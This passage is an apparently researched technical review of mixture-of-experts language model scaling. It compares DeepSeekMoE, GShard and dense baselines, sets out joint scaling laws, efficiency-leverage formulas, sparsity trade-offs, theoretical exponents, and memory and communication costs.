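The DeepSeekMoE paper first compared models with about 2 billion total parameters, all trained on 100 billion tokens. The baseline, GShard, is an earlier Google design that sends each token to two full-size experts. It reached a loss of 1.867 on the Pile, compared with 1.808 for DeepSeekMoE with the same total and active parameters. GShard needed experts 1.5 times as large to match DeepSeekMoE's loss. A dense model with 16 times the ordinary feed-forward parameters, all of them active, reached 1.806 but used almost six times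 as much compute per token as DeepSeekMoE.

Ablations, in which the team changed one part of the design at a time, support both ideas. Adding one shared expert to GShard improved most benchmark scores, and splitting each expert into two and then four improved results further. The number of shared experts mattered little, with losses of 1.808, 1.806 and 1.811 for one, two and four. When the team switched off the shared expert in a trained model and activated one more routed expert instead, the loss jumped to 2.414. The finished model therefore relies heavily on its shared expert, but a model trained without one would have had a lower loss than 2.414.

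The team then trained larger models and compared them with DeepSeek's own dense models.

| | 16B total | 145B total | 142B total, half as many experts active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 2.8B | 22.2B | 12.2B |
| Expert size, relative to an ordinary layer | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Dense model for comparison | 7B | 67B | 67B |
| Training tokens | 2 trillion | 245 billion | 245 billion |
| Share of dense compute | 40.5% | 28.5% | 18.2% |

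All three models matched their dense counterparts overall and had slightly lower loss on the Pile, although they did worse on some multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. The best evidence for the design is a comparison with a 137-billion-parameter GShard model, trained on the same data as the 145-billion model with nearly the same compute. The GShard model's loss was 1.961, worse than the dense model's 1.905, while DeepSeekMoE reached 1.876. Whether MoE beat the dense model at this scale therefore depended on the design of the experts. A follow-up to the 2024 scaling study, *Scaling Fine-Grained MoE Beyond 50B Parameters* (2025), tested small experts in models with up to 56 billion total parameters, and Ludziejewski describes small experts as standard practice in recent MoE models.

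These comparisons do not measure an exponent, so the fall from 40.5 to 28.5 percent does not show that the saving grows with scale. There are only two scales, and the larger models also had smaller experts. The percentages depend on which dense models the team had available, and they aren't savings at equal loss. The dense 7B model was trained on about 290 tokens per parameter and the 67B model on fewer than 4, so a smaller dense model trained on more text would probably have made better use of the 67B model's compute. The learning-rate schedules also differed, since the 16-billion-parameter model's rate fell in steps near the end of training, while the 145-billion-parameter model's stayed constant after the warm-up.

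The comparison at 145 billion total parameters is a better check on the undertraining explanation. The MoE model was trained on 245 billion tokens, or only 11 tokens per active parameter, which is about half of Chinchilla's ratio. It still beat a dense model with three times as many active parameters.

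## Do later studies find that the advantage grows with compute?

The joint scaling law of Ludziejewski et al. predicts that the advantage of MoE grows slowly with compute. With 32 experts, the saving rises from 2.8-fold at 10^20 FLOPs to 3.3-fold at 10^22. Ludziejewski et al. varied tokens, model size and the number of experts together, whereas Clark et al. trained every model on the same number of tokens and Krajewski et al. kept the expansion rate at 64 in most of their MoE models.

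### A law in which experts change both exponents

For any given number of experts, the joint law has the Chinchilla form, with N_act as the model size. The number of experts enters through Ê, Clark et al.'s saturating version of E, and shifts both exponents:

α = 0.189 − 0.0098 ln Ê

β = 0.178 + 0.0259 ln Ê

More experts therefore lower α, in line with Clark et al.'s trend on fixed data, and raise β.

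The table gives the exponents and the compute savings calculated from the published coefficients. Each saving compares compute-optimal MoE and dense models with the same loss, and the budget shown is the dense model's.

| Experts | α | β | γ | Saving at 10^20 FLOPs | At 10^22 | At 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 0.182 | 0.197 | 0.0944 | – | – | – |
| 4 | 0.173 | 0.219 | 0.0967 | 1.4× | 1.5× | 1.8× |
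| 32 | 0.156 | 0.265 | 0.0981 | 2.8× | 3.3× | 4.3× |

A 2.8-fold saving means 64 percent fewer FLOPs, and a 3.3-fold saving means 70 percent fewer. The bottom row is extrapolated, because the largest 32-expert run used only about 3 × 10^19 FLOPs. The law predicted the 30 runs with the lowest losses well, with a typical error of 0.004. But the better exponent lowers the predicted loss at 10^22 FLOPs by only about 0.013, so a small bias in the fit could remove the growth in the advantage or double it.

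These savings are much smaller than the 11-fold saving that Krajewski et al.'s coefficients imply for full-size experts at 10^20 FLOPs. Krajewski et al.'s use of 64 experts explains little of the difference. In the joint law, each doubling of the number of experts from 4 to 32 raises the saving by about 27 percent, so 64 experts would give a saving of only about 3.5-fold. Tuning may explain more, because Ludziejewski et al. set the learning rate separately for each model size and number of experts, whereas Krajewski et al. used one rate that was probably too low, especially for dense models.

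At Clark et al.'s 130 billion tokens, the joint law predicts that the 32-expert model's loss is lower than the dense model's by 0.22 at 100 million active parameters, 0.14 at 1 billion and 0.09 at 10 billion. The gap shrinks with size, as Clark et al. found, but never closes, because the MoE model's data term is 0.09 lower and the dense model's size term is never more than 0.025 lower. To match the MoE model at those three sizes, a dense model needs 3.5, 3.2 and 3.4 times the MoE model's active parameters. Under Clark et al.'s law for 32 experts, that ratio falls from 4.1 to 2.2.

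### Efficiency leverage

Tian and colleagues fitted a formula for the compute multiplier itself. They trained more than 300 models, with budgets of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, and varied the activation ratio A (the share of experts that process each token) and the granularity G. Their law is

leverage = Â^x, with x = 1.23 − 0.0761 log C − 0.117 log G + 0.0167 (log G)²

where Â is A plus 0.0163, an adjustment that makes the leverage level off when very few experts are active. The paper doesn't give the bases of the logarithms, but base 10 for C and base 2 for G reproduce its main prediction. With 3.1 percent of experts active, G = 12 and 10^22 FLOPs, Â is 0.0473 and x is −0.649, so the leverage is 7.2.

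For a fixed design, this formula makes leverage a power law in compute. At 3.1 percent activation, leverage grows as C^0.10, or about 26 percent for each tenfold increase in compute. It is 4.6 at 10^20 FLOPs and would reach 14.5 at 10^25. This corresponds to a compute exponent γ about 10 percent better than the dense one, compared with 4 percent better in the joint law.

Tian et al. fitted their loss curves without a floor, but that would tend to hide growth in the multiplier rather than create it. Tuning is a more serious concern, because they derived their rules for learning rate and batch size from a design with 7.8 percent activation and checked them between 4.7 and 10.9 percent. The sparsest designs, which have the highest leverage, fall outside that range.

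The two studies also disagree about how MoE improves γ, though both find that it does. In the joint law, β/α rises from 1.08 for dense models to 1.70 with 32 experts. Tian et al. found that the best model size grows as C^0.54 for dense models and C^0.51 for MoE models, which implies that β/α falls from 1.18 to 1.04.

Their best granularity, G, is 8 to 12. They define G as the model's width divided by the expert's width, multiplied by two. Krajewski et al. multiply by four instead, so the best range in Krajewski et al.'s units is 16 to 24. At 3.1 percent activation, the best G gives about 38 percent more leverage than the coarsest experts they tested, whatever the compute budget. Granularity therefore changes only the constant in this law too.

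To test the law, the group trained two models on the same trillion tokens: Ling-mini-beta, which has 0.85 billion active parameters out of 17.5 billion, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. Their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other, and their average benchmark scores were 45.5 for the MoE model and 44.0 for the dense one. The dense model has 7.2 times as many active parameters, so the leverage is about 7.

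This result confirms the leverage at one budget, about 5 × 10^21 FLOPs. Measuring how leverage changes with compute would take similar pairs at other budgets. For this design, the formula predicts a leverage of 4.9 at the top of the fitted range and 6.5 at the test budget, so the result is consistent with the predicted growth. It is equally consistent with a constant leverage of 7 that the small runs underestimated.

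Tian et al. also point out that Ling-mini-beta learned more slowly at first and then caught up, which they take as evidence that Clark et al. undertrained their MoE models. But the dense model has seven times as many active parameters, and larger models generally learn more from each token, so the slow start may have had little to do with routing.

### When sparsity grows with the budget

A developer with more compute can also change the design. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) measured how the best sparsity (the share of inactive experts) depends on the compute budget, from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 FLOPs. With no limit on total parameters, sparser models were better at every budget, and the best sparsity was close to 100 percent. The curve of loss against sparsity had about the same slope at every budget. This is mild evidence that the multiplier grows with compute, because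 a dense model needs more extra compute to achieve the same reduction in loss at larger scales.

*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) finds the same pattern at five budgets. It uses a formula like Abnar et al.'s, in which the exponents are the same at every sparsity but one term depends only on sparsity. Because that term does not shrink with model size or data, models with different sparsity can have different loss floors, and the multiplier can change with scale even though the exponents are the same.

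Abnar et al. found that the best sparsity rises with the budget only when total parameters are fixed. In contrast, Ludziejewski et al. calculated that when memory is limited, the best number of experts falls as the budget grows. The second result is easier to explain. If a model can't get any larger, extra compute has to go into more tokens or more computation per token, and a denser model does more of the latter.

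If memory can grow too, increasing sparsity with scale can steepen the loss curve even when no single design has a better exponent than a dense model. Suppose a 4-expert model always needs 1.4 times less compute than a dense model to reach the same loss, and a 32-expert model always needs 2.8 times less. If a developer uses 4 experts at 10^20 FLOPs and 32 at 10^23, the saving doubles over a thousandfold increase in compute, just as it would with an exponent 10 percent better than the dense one. The steepening ends when adding experts stops helping. In Tian et al.'s formula, activating 3.1 percent of the model gives a leverage of 7.2 at 10^22 FLOPs, and even an activation ratio close to zero would give only about 14.

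### Where dense models still win

*Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) trained over 2,000 models with 10 million to 300 million active parameters, using about 20 tokens per active parameter. At 10 million and 20 million active parameters, every MoE design did worse than the dense model. MoE models did better than dense ones when trained on 20 times more data at 10 million, or 5 times more at 20 million. The paper concludes that MoE needs a minimum amount of compute, rather than a minimum model size.

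That is plausible, but these models are unusual. The 10-million-parameter model has only about 111,000 parameters outside its embedding tables, so the experts replace a tiny part of it. Its standard training run of 200 million tokens has only about 190 updates, because each update uses about a million tokens. In those updates, the router has to learn where to send tokens while the experts are still changing. Twenty times more data allows about 3,800 updates. The group also used one learning rate throughout, chosen to suit models with more than 100 million parameters.

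Li et al. report that even poor MoE designs often beat dense models at 50 million active parameters and above. Their random-seed check doesn't fit this well, since a 64-expert model at 50 million had an average loss of 5.70, against 5.38 for the dense model. From 50 million upwards, adding total parameters kept lowering the loss, even when a layer stored 128 times as many expert parameters as it used. The best experts were also smaller in larger models. They were between a quarter and a half the size of the ordinary layer at 50 million active parameters, and an eighth or less at 300 million. This supports Krajewski et al.'s finding that the best granularity rises with model size, rather than Tian et al.'s fixed optimum.

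### What theory predicts

In *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), Liu and Gore argue that general features of transformers fix the exponents, and that design choices change only the coefficients. They separate three sources of loss:

- Incomplete training adds a loss that falls as D^(−1/3). They attribute this to the softmax function, which turns a model's scores into probabilities and learns sharply peaked predictions slowly.
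- Limited width adds a loss proportional to 1/width, because the model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, and the features interfere.
- Limited depth adds a loss proportional to 1/depth, because layers do similar work and their errors average out.

The number of parameters, N, is roughly proportional to width² × depth. At the best shape, width and depth grow together, so both are proportional to N^(1/3), and the loss from limited size falls as N^(−1/3). With α and β both equal to 1/3, 1/γ = 1/α + 1/β = 6, so γ = 1/6.

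This is close to the 0.178 from the refitted Chinchilla runs, but well above the dense values of 0.063 and 0.094 in the two MoE studies. Liu and Gore suggest that data affects the exponents more strongly early in training, before predictions become sharply peaked. They expect MoE to change mainly the depth coefficient and not the exponents, provided the same mechanisms apply, but they tested the theory only on dense models. If they are right, the changes in α and β in the joint law must come from the fitting procedure or from models too small to show their long-run behaviour.

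Zoubeirou a Mayaki also derives the same scaling exponents for MoE models as for dense ones, but under restrictive assumptions: bounded parameters, squared-error loss and a router flexible enough to divide the data cleanly among experts. The bound on how well the model can approximate a function depends on the number of active parameters or the number of experts, whichever is larger. Practical models have far more active parameters than experts, so adding experts does not improve this bound. The paper's experiments match the predicted routing penalty only when the model has at most eight experts for each active one, and most current designs have more.

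Chen and colleagues found evidence that architecture can change an exponent. They did not test MoE, but they cite Krajewski et al. as an example. Besides growing models during training, they tried an operation that rescales the signal between groups of layers and adds back an earlier signal. It requires no extra parameters or FLOPs under their accounting, and its compute multiplier rose from 1.12 at 10^18 FLOPs to 1.25 at 10^20. When they made the model deeper instead, the multiplier stayed at 1.08, which is a change in the constant, not the exponent. They also trained one of their growing models with eight times the largest compute budget used in the fit, and its loss was slightly better than predicted.

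They also found that tuning can easily hide a change in the exponent. When they trained the modified model with settings tuned for the standard transformer, the improvement in its exponent disappeared. MoE studies have the same problem, and using the same settings for both architectures can bias the comparison either way, depending on which architecture the settings suit better.

### Memory, inference and communication

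For 10^22 training FLOPs, the joint law recommends a dense model with 18.8 billion parameters or a 32-expert model with 12.2 billion active ones. The MoE model stores about 270 billion in total. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 530 gigabytes, against 38 for the dense model. Ludziejewski et al. also calculated the best number of experts for three common amounts of memory, where 1 means a dense model:

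| Training FLOPs | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10^22 | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10^23 | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10^24 | 1 | 1 | 16 |

With memory fixed, MoE's advantage shrinks as compute grows, and on a single 80-gigabyte chip the dense model is best by 10^24 FLOPs. But MoE doesn't always need more memory. The group trained models with 1.1 billion total parameters using equal compute, and the versions with two and four experts beat the dense one. The MoE models had fewer active parameters, so they could train on more tokens with the same compute.

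Those two models also need 36 and 61 percent fewer FLOPs per token when generating text. The saving in time can be smaller, because the hardware also has to read the weights from memory. If 64 tokens each go to one of 64 experts at random, the hardware has to read the weights of about 40 different experts to do the same arithmetic that a dense layer does with one set of weights.

A compute multiplier based on loss can overstate the advantage of mixture-of-experts models on some tasks. Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models did worse on a reading-comprehension test than dense models with the same loss, although not on tests of language understanding or world knowledge. They suggest this is because sparser models do less computation per token. Ling-mini-beta scored 35.7 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, against 48.0 for its dense counterpart, but did better on another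 logic test.

Communication between chips matters most for the slope. Large MoE models spread their experts across many chips, so tokens have to travel to their experts and back in every MoE layer. A constant overhead would lower the compute multiplier by the same factor at every scale, but an overhead that grows with the number of chips would also slow the multiplier's growth. In the joint law, the 32-expert saving grows by only 19 percent between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOPs. If MoE training lost 16 percent of its speed relative to dense training over that range, the saving in time would not grow. Neither Ludziejewski et al. nor Tian et al. include communication in their laws. Chen et al. report that their multipliers grow in measured training time as well as in FLOPs.
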